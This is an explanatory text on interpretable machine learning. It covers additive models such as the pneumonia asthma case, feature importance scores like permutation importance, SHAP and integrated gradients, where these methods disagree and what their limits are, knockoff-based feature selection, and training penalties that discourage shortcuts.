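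| Part of the model | All in the pair term | After separation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.25 |
| Smoker / non-smoker | 0 / 0 | +0.25 / −0.25 |
| Asbestos / no asbestos | 0 / 0 | +0.25 / −0.25 |
| Pair term | 1 for both, otherwise 0 | +0.25 for both or neither, −0.25 for exactly one |

Both versions give one point to smokers who work with asbestos and zero to everybody else.

Lengerich and colleagues prefer the separated version because its pair term contains only what no sum of single-feature curves could express. Their program subtracts each row's average from that row of the pair table and adds it to the curve of the corresponding feature. It does the same for the columns and repeats both steps until every row and column average is zero. It then moves the average of each curve into the constant. Predictions don't change, because the program adds back elsewhere whatever it subtracts.

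In a model of California house prices, the original heat map for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. After the separation, it no longer did. Fitting single curves first, as an EBM does, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In intensive care data, separation still clearly changed an EBM's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a substance that builds up when the kidneys fail.

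The averages also depend on how many people are in each group. When Lengerich and colleagues analysed the Florida recidivism data, changing the assumed population changed the strength of the effects but not their direction. A curve from a model with pair terms therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated population.

### The asthma curve

The best-known use of additive models goes back to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the version of linear regression for yes-or-no questions. But a rule-learning program in the same project produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

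The pattern was real. Caruana and colleagues explain that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a talk on the study, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma tend to seek help sooner. The planned use was dangerous because a hospital that followed the prediction would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

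The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by removing asthma from the data and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they had no way to find other patterns of this kind. For instance, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive care. They used logistic regression instead, where a negative weight on asthma was easy to see and change.

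Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model's asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the rule-learning program had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those patterns in the 1990s.

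Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair the asthma term. The first is to set it to zero, which removes it without shifting the average risk score, because every term averages zero. A patient with asthma then gets the same estimate as a similar patient without it, which is probably still too low because asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. The second is to redraw the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Doctors would have to choose the size of the increase, because most of the asthma patients in the data received intensive care.

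Editing the finished model is safer than changing the data and retraining. InterpretML warns that if users force a curve to rise or fall during training, the program may compensate through a correlated feature and hide the problem. Removing the asthma column could similarly shift part of its effect to chronic lung disease. Anyone who edits a curve must also check any pair terms that contain the same feature.

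### What the asthma case leaves open

The asthma curve shows which patients died under the care they received, but not why. The doctors supplied the explanation. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of their curves as causal, and note that adding or removing features would change the curves for the others. Their age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first jump, but either jump could be an accident of the data.

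In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unedited model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know who will die under usual care, and patients with asthma do die less often under that care. Repairing the curve may therefore make the model less accurate on past patients, even though it makes the model safer to use.

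The case also gives little evidence about whether doctors would notice errors that look plausible. Doctors know that asthma is bad for the lungs, so this curve stood out, but they might have missed a harmful curve that matched their expectations. The paper does not test whether the repaired model leads to better decisions about real patients. It does show that a model can make such patterns visible without losing accuracy on this dataset, where the model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest.

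Checking every curve also becomes impractical in large models. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 3,956 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Because it has more than 4,000 terms, they examined individual patients and sorted the terms by how much each raised that patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the largest contributions came from frequent earlier stays, including 19 in the past year. Sorting the terms explains a single prediction well, but a misleading curve could go unnoticed if it rarely ranks near the top. In Lipton's terms, the model is decomposable but far from simulatable.

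### Curves made by neural networks

A neural additive model replaces the small trees with small neural networks, one for each feature, and trains them together. The networks can be complicated, but each takes a single number, so a plot of its output shows everything it does. Later versions share parts between the networks to save space, add terms for pairs of features, or estimate how uncertain each curve is. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) review these models in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*.

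Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, go further and apply curves to sums of other curves. Gao and colleagues give the formula for *n* features as

F(x) = Σ Φ_q ( Σ φ_{q,p}(x_p) ), with *q* from 1 to 2n + 1 and *p* from 1 to *n*.

In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each inner curve φ takes one feature, and each outer curve Φ takes a sum of inner curves. This allows features to interact. For example, the product of two positive numbers is e^(log x₁ + log x₂), where the inner curves are logarithms and the outer one is an exponential. Users can plot every curve, and can sometimes remove the unimportant ones and replace the rest with a short formula. This appeals to scientists looking for laws in data.

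But plotting every curve does not make the whole network readable. For the 46 pneumonia features, the formula has 93 outer curves and 4,278 inner ones. Age would affect the prediction through 93 of the inner curves, and its effect through each outer curve would also depend on the other features. Practical KANs can be smaller or have more layers, but they are hard to read for the same reason.

KANs have also proved hard to train. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hou and co-authors that found KANs often needed much more computation than ordinary networks, trained unstably and performed worse as models or the number of inputs grew. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) lists heavy computation, sensitivity to settings and numerical instability among the most pressing problems, although one variant it covers, DeepOKAN, reached a lower loss in fewer training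 steps. So far KANs look most useful for small scientific problems where a short formula may exist.

### Equal accuracy, different stories

The main objection to additive models is that correlated features can make their curves arbitrary. Suppose that in a bank's data, large debts always come with large monthly repayments. A model could attribute the whole effect on risk to debts or to repayments, or split it between them. It could even make risk rise steeply with debts and fall with repayments, so the two curves mostly cancel. All these models make the same predictions for the bank's customers.

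Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It occurs when a curve for one feature nearly equals a sum of curves for other features. Adding that curve to the model's curve for the first feature, and subtracting the others from the model's curves for their features, then barely changes the predictions. Zhang and colleagues point out that setting every curve's average to zero doesn't prevent this, and that flexible models such as neural additive models make it worse.

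The curves are still faithful to the model, since they determine exactly how its output changes with each feature. They are less reliable as evidence about the borrowers or defendants themselves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares additive models trained on the Florida recidivism data with several methods. A greedy version of the EBM gave race almost no effect, while a model made of smooth curves, known as splines, gave it a strong one. Their AUCs were 0.745 and 0.743, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. An auditor could have reached opposite conclusions about racial bias in the data depending on which model they picked.

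Greedy training tends to give correlated features no effect of their own. If race is correlated with other features, the model can use those instead, and its race curve will look harmless. To find bias, Chang and colleagues therefore recommend models that spread effects over many features, even though such models are less sparse. They also found that the greedy version predicted worse for some small groups. In census data on income, its loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other". In the recidivism data, its loss was 6% higher for Asian defendants, but this is weak evidence because there were only 31 of them.

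The type of curve a model uses also affects which patterns appear. In intensive-care data, the EBM's curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors begin stronger treatment at those values. Splines smoothed out the dips. But when Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225, so a jump in an EBM's curve may come from the data or from the method. Across ten datasets, Chang and colleagues judged tree-based models the most trustworthy overall. Caruana, a co-author, helped develop the EBM, though the paper also reports that two other methods recovered known curves better in the worst case.

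One proposed remedy is to penalise correlation between the curves during training. Zhang and colleagues found that this makes the answer more stable but not necessarily correct. If two features are identical, the penalty makes the model choose one arbitrarily. In another of their tests, the outcome depended directly on three features, and they replaced one of these with a related feature. The typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, an increase about the size of the variation between runs, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer the correct set.

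*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) finds that correlated features make SHAP explanations of ordinary boosted trees unstable, and that training one very large model makes the instability worse.

*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each curve would change if someone collected new data and trained the model again. The usual method is to retrain many times on random samples, which is slow. Fang and colleagues instead change the training so that each new tree enters a running average of all the trees so far. This lets them prove how the curves vary and calculate a confidence interval for each one, in a time that doesn't grow with the number of cases. The intervals help a doctor judge whether a bump in a curve is noise. But the proof assumes that the true pattern is a sum of single-feature curves,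 and the intervals only cover retraining with the same method, so an auditor could not learn from them that a different method gives a different race curve.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several good models from the Rashomon set instead of one. An auditor who saw the flat race curve next to the steep one would know that both fit the data, and would have to look for other evidence, such as how the police and courts produced the records. Comparing models takes more of the expert's time, and it works only if the models really differ.

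## What does a feature importance score measure, and when does it mislead?

A curve shows how a prediction changes over the whole range of a feature. People often want a single number for how much each feature matters, even for black boxes, which have no curves to read. *Feature Importance* (2023) separates three things such a number could describe: how much a particular model relies on the feature, how much the feature helps anyone predict the outcome, and whether changing the feature would change the outcome.

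The pneumonia model relied on asthma, but another good model might get some of the same information from chronic lung disease, and asthma itself didn't protect patients. A reader can't tell from a chart that ranks asthma near the top whether this model relied on asthma, whether every good model would need it, or whether asthma itself affects a patient's risk.

### Four ways to compute a score

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much worse a finished model predicts after someone shuffles one column of the data:

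permutation importance of feature *j* = average loss with column *j* shuffled − average loss with the data intact.

Shuffling the income column gives each applicant another applicant's income and leaves the other columns unchanged. This takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model.

Drop-and-retrain importance, which statisticians call LOCO (for "leave one covariate out"), deletes the column and trains a new model on what remains:

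drop-and-retrain importance of *j* = average loss of the model retrained without *j* − average loss of the full model.

Both scores summarise a whole dataset, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients explain one prediction at a time. SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among players. The features become known one after another, and each gets credit for the change in the model's expected output when its turn comes. The order matters, so SHAP averages over all of them:

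φⱼ = (1/p!) × Σ [ v(features before *j*, and *j*) − v(features before *j*) ].

The sum runs over the *p*! orders of *p* features, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The interventional version of that average fills in the unknown features with values from random people in the data. The observational version uses only people who match the applicant on the known features. Exact calculation can require v(S) for every subset of features, over a million for 20 features, so software usually relies on sampling.

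Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, starts at a reference input x′, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It adds up the slope of the output along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). SHAP scores similarly add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

### Two nearly identical features

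Suppose a bank records each borrower's debts *D* and monthly repayments *R*. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 after rescaling, and their correlation is 0.99. What a loan costs the bank is 3D plus random noise with a variance of 1. The bank's model predicts 3D and ignores repayments. With squared error as the loss, the scores are:

| Score | Debts | Repayments |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 18 | 0 |
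| Drop-and-retrain importance | 0.18 | 0 |
| SHAP, interventional | 6 | 0 |
| SHAP, observational | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| Integrated gradients from the average borrower | 6 | 0 |

The top two rows are in units of squared error. The others explain the prediction of 6 for a borrower with D = R = 2.

Shuffling debts raises this model's error by 2 × 3² = 18. A model retrained without debts predicts 2.97R and does almost as well, with an error only 9 × (1 − 0.99²) = 0.18 higher. Deleting both columns would raise the error by 9. The observational version of SHAP splits the credit almost evenly between debts and repayments, because it averages over the two orders in which they can become known. If debts become known first, the expected output goes from 0 to 6 and repayments add nothing. If repayments become known first, it goes from 0 to 5.94 and debts add 0.06.

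These numbers are all correct, but they suit different purposes. A borrower who wants a lower figure from this model needs to know that only debts affect it. A bank deciding whether to stop collecting debt figures needs the 0.18. A researcher looking for measurements that carry information about the cost would prefer the even split, because a different training run could easily have produced a model that used repayments instead. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue on these grounds that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a sparse linear model, and found that observational scores recovered more of the 40 than interventional scores did. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one by one. Predicted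 risk fell much faster when they chose the features by interventional score. This is expected because, for a linear model, that score is exactly the effect of the change.

None of the five rows shows whether debts cause the cost. If people who lose their jobs both borrow more and default more, paying off their debts might not help the bank, and the table would look the same. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for importance scores, also warns that these scores do not imply a causal effect.

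### Inputs the model never saw

Most of these methods must replace the feature they remove with something, and choosing the replacement is known as the baseline problem. The replacement can create absurd inputs. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that if a dataset records both gender and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

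Hooker and Mentch tested how correlated features distort permutation importance, using artificial data with ten features and a known linear formula. Five of the features had the same weight, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With 2,000 cases, permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger weight. For linear models, the ranking stayed correct.

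A smaller experiment shows why. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was correlated with x₁, so the training points lay along a diagonal. Shuffling x₂ moves points into the empty corners on either side of it. A tree has no training data there, so it predicts from the nearest cases, which may lie at either end of the diagonal. Shuffling x₂ therefore changes the forest's predictions, and x₂ gets a high importance score even though the outcome doesn't depend on it.

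An irrelevant feature can even get a high score in a linear model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts x₁ − x₂, where the two features are identical and unrelated to the outcome. The prediction is always zero, which is the best possible prediction here. Shuffling x₁ stops the two terms from cancelling and raises the error from 1 to 3. Ewald and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a linear model with pair terms on simulated data. The model learned 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two irrelevant features, and permutation importance marked both as relevant.

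Conditional permutation importance avoids most of this by drawing the new value from values that are plausible given the person's other features. In the bank's case, someone with high repayments would get another high debt figure, and the score for debts would fall from 18 to 0.36. Much like drop-and-retrain importance, this score measures what debts add to the other features rather than how heavily the model relies on debts. The difference can be large on real data. When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant once they retrained the forest on the shuffled data.

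The conditional version requires estimating how each feature depends on all the others. According to *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), this takes one extra regression per feature, though a simple one may be enough, while drop-and-retrain importance requires retraining the main model for every feature. The estimate can also be wrong. One approach generates artificial copies of the features, called knockoffs, and *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) warns that a fairly small error in generating them can cause large errors in the result.

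Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that a common conditional method still produces some impossible data points. The method predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, but adding a large error to a high prediction can push a value out of range. They instead use ranks to convert each feature to a bell-curve scale, shuffle the errors on that scale and convert back, which keeps every new value within the range of the data. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on each other, a condition that real data may not meet.

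SHAP has the same trouble in its interventional version. The observational version stays near real cases but can give credit to features the model doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index, and observational SHAP still gave it some importance because it is correlated with waist size and other inputs. This could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses stand-ins for race, but it would mislead an applicant. Developers can also train a model on incomplete inputs so that inputs with missing features resemble its training data. Integrated gradients also depends heavily on its reference input. With an all-black reference, xⱼ − x′ⱼ is zero for every black pixel, so a dark spot on a scan gets no credit even if the diagnosis depended on it.

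### How often do the methods disagree?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work. Of these, 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings, so features that one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom in the other. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when both scored whole regions of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

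Part of this disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. On the COMPAS data, methods that report a slope agreed with each other, as did methods that multiply a slope by the feature's value or its distance from a reference, but the two groups disagreed. In the bank's model, the slope for debts is 3 for everybody and integrated gradients gives a borrower with average debts a score of 0, and both are correct. Users seldom know which quantity they need. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, but methods that agree can all be wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, instead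 ask researchers to report the choices behind each score, including the reference input and how missing features are treated.

Scores also vary between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) applied SHAP to pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no answer, over 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' scores was below 0.5. The scores usually agreed between two tree-based models but often disagreed between a tree-based model and a linear one. Two models can both refuse an applicant while predicting quite different risks, so some of the disagreement in scores reflects real differences between the models.

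Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties at once. If one training run gives a model that relies more on debts and another gives a model that relies more on repayments, a faithful ranking has to change between runs. They checked the proof in the proof language Lean, and found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of 25 or more models makes the ranking stable, but correlated features are then declared tied. The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who reads a ranking as a fact about borrowers, but it matters less to a refused applicant, who wants to know about the one model the bank used.

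### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even for a single fixed model, SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to show what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that, like these two, are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

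Suppose a model uses only income, and puts the chance of approval at 20% for a baseline income of $30,000 and at 60% for an applicant who earns $50,000. Completeness fixes the score for income at +40 points, whether the model's curve is rising, flat or falling at $50,000. If the curve peaks at 70% for an income of $45,000 and is falling at $50,000, earning slightly more would lower her chance of approval.

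The theorem generalises this under two assumptions. The feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range of changes she is considering. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bent straight lines outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can. Take any two behaviours inside the range, such as rising and falling, and any test that tries to tell them apart from the scores alone. Then

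specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

where each term is the test's success rate on the worst-case model for one of the two behaviours. Tossing a coin achieves the same.

Worst cases may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the scores showed which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

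The theorem does not cover permutation or drop-and-retrain importance, and it does not invalidate SHAP as a way to divide the gap between a prediction and the average. Caraker and colleagues misread it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. The slope at the applicant's own values is reliable for very small changes. For larger ones, people can change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would show whether a model reacts to any of ten watermark pixels, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the model's output cannot change faster than its input.

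*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the situation is worse in one respect, because a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary scores fail even when the function is very simple. It proposes scoring groups of features together. In the bank's case, a joint score of 9 for deleting debts and repayments is more informative than separate scores of 0.18 and 0.

### When the score is exact

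For a linear model, interventional SHAP equals βⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ), where βⱼ is the feature's weight, so it can be computed without sampling. The same reasoning covers additive models without pair terms. Each feature changes the sum by the same amount regardless of which other features are already known, so its SHAP score is the value of its curve at xⱼ minus the curve's average. If the curve averages zero, the score is the value shown on the plot. A reader who has the whole curve, not just one point on it, can also use these scores to predict correctly how the sum changes when a feature changes.

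Pair terms again require a choice about how to divide credit between features. In the earlier example, where only smokers who work with asbestos get a point of risk, interventional SHAP gives such a person 0.375 for each feature. Of that, 0.25 comes from the feature's own curve and 0.125 is half of the pair term. The equal split is a convention, since nothing in the model assigns the joint effect to either feature.

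The weights themselves may also be arbitrary. On the bank's data, a model that predicts 1.5D + 1.5R has an error of 1.045, compared with 1 for the model that uses only debts. The first model gives each feature a permutation importance of 4.5, while the second gives 18 to debts and 0 to R. Every score for a single prediction still depends on the reference chosen for comparison. In the bank's original model, a borrower with debts of 1 gets +3 when the reference is the average borrower, whose debts are 0. If the average refused applicant has debts of 2, the same borrower gets −3 when that applicant is the reference.

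## How can feature importance shape a model while it is being designed?

A designer who measures importance early can still drop inputs, repair the data or change the training objective. Suppose the bank starts again with two hundred features and wants a short, readable loan model.

### Choosing the inputs

The usual first step is to make every input cost something during training. For a linear model with weights β₁ to βₚ, the two standard penalties are:

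L0: average loss + λ × (number of weights that are not zero)

L1: average loss + λ × (|β₁| + … + |βₚ|)

With squared error and uncorrelated features rescaled to a variance of 1, the L0 and L1 penalties both have simple solutions. The L0 penalty leaves a weight unchanged if its square is greater than λ and otherwise sets it to zero. The L1 penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero. With λ = 1, weights of 3, 1.2 and 0.2 become 3, 1.2 and 0 under L0, and 2.5, 0.7 and 0 under L1. L1 shrinks the weights it keeps, but a computer can solve it quickly even with thousands of features. L0, which RiskSLIM uses for its point scores, requires a search through combinations of features.

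Neither penalty handles duplicate features well. If two columns are identical, the L1 penalty is the same for any split of a weight of 3 into two positive parts, while the L0 penalty keeps one column arbitrarily. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, add that a feature's presence in a sparse model doesn't show how heavily the model relies on it.

Deleting the features with the lowest importance scores all at once is even riskier. Debts and repayments each had low drop-and-retrain scores in the earlier example, but deleting both would raise the error by 9. It is safer to delete one feature, retrain, and recompute the scores.

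### Fake features as a control group

With two hundred candidates, some features will fit the bank's past loans by luck, and a penalty doesn't show how many of the survivors are of this kind. The statisticians Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès addressed the problem in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). The false discovery rate is the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. A feature is irrelevant here if it adds nothing about the outcome for someone who already has the other features. Their method works like this:

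1. A program makes a fake copy, or knockoff, of every feature without using the outcomes. Exchanging any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, including every correlation.
2. The program trains one model on all 400 columns and scores each column. *A Pipeline for Variable Selection and False Discovery Rate Control* (2020), for example, fits a penalised logistic regression and uses the largest penalty at which a column enters the model.
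3. For each feature, the program subtracts the copy's score from the original's. The difference, W, tends to be large and positive for a relevant feature. An irrelevant feature and its copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive.
4. The program finds the lowest threshold t at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q, the false discovery rate the bank will accept. It selects the features with W ≥ t.

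The bank can estimate how many irrelevant features beat their copies by luck by counting the features that lose to their copies by the same margin, since about as many irrelevant features should lose as win. Suppose q is 20%, and at some threshold 30 features beat their copies while 5 copies beat their originals. Since (1 + 5)/30 is 20%, the program selects the 30. The guarantee is an average over many datasets, so any one selection may contain more than six irrelevant features. Because of the added 1, the program selects either no features or at least five when q is 20%, so it is unsuitable for picking the best three.

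Barber and Candès proved their guarantee for linear models with at least as many cases as features. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced a more general version, called model-X knockoffs, and applied it to a British study of Crohn's disease. *Knockoffs with Side Information* (2020) explains that this version assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on the features, but requires knowing the distribution of the features. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the errors in estimating that distribution, and recommends the method for genetics, where researchers can estimate it accurately. A bank whose data has two hundred loosely related columns has less reason to expect an accurate estimate.

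Correlated features also weaken the test. Debts and repayments have a correlation of 0.99, so the copy of debts must have the same correlation with repayments, which forces it to have a correlation of at least 0.96 with debts. The original can then reliably score higher than its copy only if the bank has a great deal of data. With less data, the program may select neither feature, even though the bank needs one of them.

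### Finding faulty inputs

A feature can pass all these tests and still not belong in the model. Suppose one column records whether the bank has sent an account to debt collectors. It predicts default almost perfectly, but it is empty for every new applicant. Its importance would be far higher than any other feature's, which should lead the designer to ask when staff fill in the column.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which systems trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays relied on incidental marks such as hospital tags, and did poorly on images from elsewhere. A tag can identify the hospital, and some hospitals treat more pneumonia than others, so the tag can help predict pneumonia even though it shows nothing about the lungs. In a collection of skin images that Heo and colleagues used, patches beside harmless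 spots gave networks a similar shortcut.

When feature importance suggests that a model relies on a suspicious cue, a separate test can check whether it does. *UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers using cases where such a cue is present but the correct label is not the one the cue suggests. On X-rays, this would mean comparing healthy patients whose images carry the tag with healthy patients whose images do not. If a model diagnosed pneumonia in 60 of 200 healthy patients with the tag and 20 of 200 without it, the difference would be about five standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The test would be impossible if every tagged patient in the data had pneumonia, because it needs healthy patients with the tag.

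Ordinary feature importance scores can miss shortcuts that a model has learned. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, traced predictions back to regions of particular training images and found shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution methods had missed. An importance chart that shows no shortcuts is therefore weak evidence that the training data are free of them.

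A feature that stands in for a protected trait is harder to judge, because it may also be a legitimate predictor. Fisher and colleagues cite earlier convictions for minor offences. These may help predict new offences, but police arrest some groups more often for minor offences, so the convictions also carry information about race. A high importance score gives designers a reason to examine this feature, but people still have to decide whether to use it.

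Finding faults also depends on showing the model to people who know the data. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin recalls her work on New York's power grid, where the records included cable installations from the 1880s. A black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power engineers could help correct both the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes. This is her own recollection and she gives no figures, but it shows a benefit that a ranking of features alone would not have given her.

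### Ruling out bad reasons

Sometimes a designer wants to keep a feature but limit how the model uses it. In an additive model, a program can impose a monotonic effect, such as risk that never falls as debt rises, by averaging neighbouring steps that are out of order. If four equally large groups of borrowers, from low to high debt, get contributions of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the corrected curve is 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The dip may have been noise, but if it reflected something real, such as stricter checks on large borrowers, the correction hides it.

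Images need another approach, because the part that a model should ignore may be in a different place each time. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an expert mark the irrelevant inputs in each training example, and penalise the network for being sensitive to them. They minimise

Σₙ [ −log(probability of the right answer) + λ₁ Σ_d ( A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk )² ] + λ₂ Σ θ².

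Here x_nd is input *d* of example *n*, and A_nd is 1 if the expert marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The network gives answer *k* the probability ŷ_nk. The derivative measures how much these probabilities would change if the input changed slightly, so the middle term is zero when small changes in any marked input have no effect on the probabilities. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

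Ross and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, adding a small grey square to a random corner of each. In training, the shade of the square depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on images without squares. In a second experiment, they added four measurements of flowers to a small table of breast cancer data. An ordinary network was right 92% of the time, but only 81% once they removed the flower columns from the test data. With the penalty, the network's accuracy was almost the same with or without those columns.

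Choosing λ₁ by accuracy on held-out data, as is usual, fails here because those data often contain the same misleading pattern. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. Marking inputs also takes work. On small artificial images that either of two rules could classify, marking about a thousand examples, or 5% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other. Fifty marked examples were enough if every training step included some of them.

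They also tried the penalty without an expert. After training one network, a program marks the inputs to which that network was most sensitive and trains a second network to avoid them. On the digits, the second network already avoided the squares and matched the normal accuracy. The method doesn't determine which network relies on better inputs, so a person still has to choose between them.

In both experiments, the researchers had planted the faults, so they knew what to mark. Heo and colleagues later found a deeper weakness. They showed that a network can be insensitive to a marked input at every training example and still depend on it between those examples. In their two-dimensional illustration, the boundary between two classes should have been vertical, but it curved away from the training points. Making the whole network very smooth straightened the boundary, but smoothing can reduce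 accuracy.

Their alternative is to change the marked inputs during training and still require the right answer. This covers larger changes than a slope does, but it works badly when there are many irrelevant inputs. They prove this for a linear model with one slightly noisy relevant feature and several decoys that match the outcome exactly in training. In one version, the relevant feature's weight falls from 0.91 with one decoy to 0.10 with ninety. Combining these changes with the slope penalty worked best in their experiments, cutting the error rate by 20% to 90% compared with the best earlier method. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) also reports higher accuracy than the slope penalty alone on three datasets with misleading features.

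### When reliance moves elsewhere

A model penalised for using one feature can still get the same information from another. If the bank penalised all sensitivity to debts, training would produce the model that predicts 2.97 times repayments. Its importance score for debts would be zero, yet its predictions would still correlate with debts at 0.99. If the penalised feature were race and the other were postcode, a designer could mistake this model for a fair one.

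The same thing can happen inside a network. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a vision network to tell land birds from water birds. Every land bird in the 2,066 training images appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the labels gave no reason to prefer the bird to the background. To supply one, the researchers showed the network 64 other birds on both backgrounds and averaged the difference in its representation. This gave a direction *v* that stands for the background. They then minimised

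task loss + λ × average of (slope of the output along *v*)².

This is the simplest of several penalties tested. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties.

They got these results only when they updated *v* during training. When they kept it fixed, the network began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing *v* every 50 steps tracked this change, and accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 85% to 95%.

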